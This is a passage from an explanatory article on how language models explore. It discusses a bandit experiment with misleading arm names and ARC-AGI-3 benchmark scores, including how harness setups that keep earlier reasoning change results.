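| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Trying an arm called "Highest" first is reasonable, since names usually carry information, but staying with it is a mistake. A model that keeps pulling it gets a reward of 25 every time, which is consistent with the belief that the other arms give even less. That belief is a decoy in the sense defined earlier. Pulling each of the other arms once would show that it is false, because the rewards had no randomness.

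The size of the effect varied. Gemini was almost unaffected by most names, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing recommendation task where the names conflicted with its knowledge of people's preferences. A warning about misleading names usually lowered regret when the names were misleading and raised it when they were helpful. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and did not test the strongest models of 2026, so the results establish a weakness only in the models tested.

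Models also explored much more after a negative reward than after a positive one, even though adding a constant to every reward does not change which arm is best. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from their training text what rewards normally look like, and so treated a positive number as good enough.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, is a more demanding test. It puts a model into an unfamiliar two-dimensional game without explaining the rules or the goal, and the model has to discover both by acting. The score compares how many actions the model needs with how many people needed, so unnecessary exploration lowers it. People can solve all the games, though OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

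When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score among the frontier systems tested was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Scores rose quickly after that, but they depended heavily on how the test was set up.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
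| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 100 percent figure for its successor is from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that it required the adapted setup. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 percent for the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

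OpenAI attributes the setup's large effect to what the model can retain. In the standard setup it examined, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the model lost the oldest parts too. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarizes old material instead of deleting it. A learner with fixed weights can store what it has learned only in its text, so deleting the text partly undoes its exploration.

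The model, and not just the harness (the software that connects it to a test), clearly made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score. Astra reached 62.7 percent without keeping its earlier reasoning, while keeping it raised GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3 percent. The comparison is rough because Sol's figure comes from the public games and Astra's from a set that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. Still, the title of Constantin's (2026) article, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far.

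In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, which it could not have done by trying everything. This contradicts ARC Prize's prediction that models might eventually solve the games but would need many more exploratory actions than people. The model kept compact notes on the rules, the positions of objects and its unfinished plans.

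Such exploration doesn't require a separate exploration algorithm. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses the open-source model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and scored 75.56 percent on a public leaderboard. The system tests hypotheses about a game with short series of actions, and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. These files serve partly as a posterior, although they contain no probabilities.

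A model can be good at inferring rules from given examples and still score poorly on ARC-AGI-3. The previous version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, supplies solved examples of each puzzle, so the model has to infer a rule but does not have to gather evidence. In ARC Prize's table, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 percent. ARC-AGI-3 also requires memory and long plans, so the gap does not measure exploration alone.

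For the same reason, a high score doesn't show exactly how well a model explores. The action count includes both actions that test a rule and actions that carry out a plan. A model can use fewer actions by choosing better experiments, learning more from each result, or wasting fewer moves once it understands the game. Expectations from pretraining may also help in games that people designed around simple objects and movements.

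The games are deterministic, too. If pushing a block moves it once, pushing it again in the same situation will have the same effect, so one observation is enough. In a bandit with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, an agent needs hundreds of pulls to tell the arms apart with confidence. ARC Prize says the benchmark has a narrow scope and closed-ended goals, and does not represent the complexity of the real world.

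The swapped-names bandit had no randomness either, yet two of the three models did badly on it. This may be partly because they were weaker than GPT-6 Astra. But a game also gives a model a reason to explore that the bandit doesn't. A player who misunderstands the rules gets stuck on a level, which shows that something is wrong. In the bandit, a model that pulls an inferior arm keeps getting a positive reward, with no sign that another arm would give three times as much.
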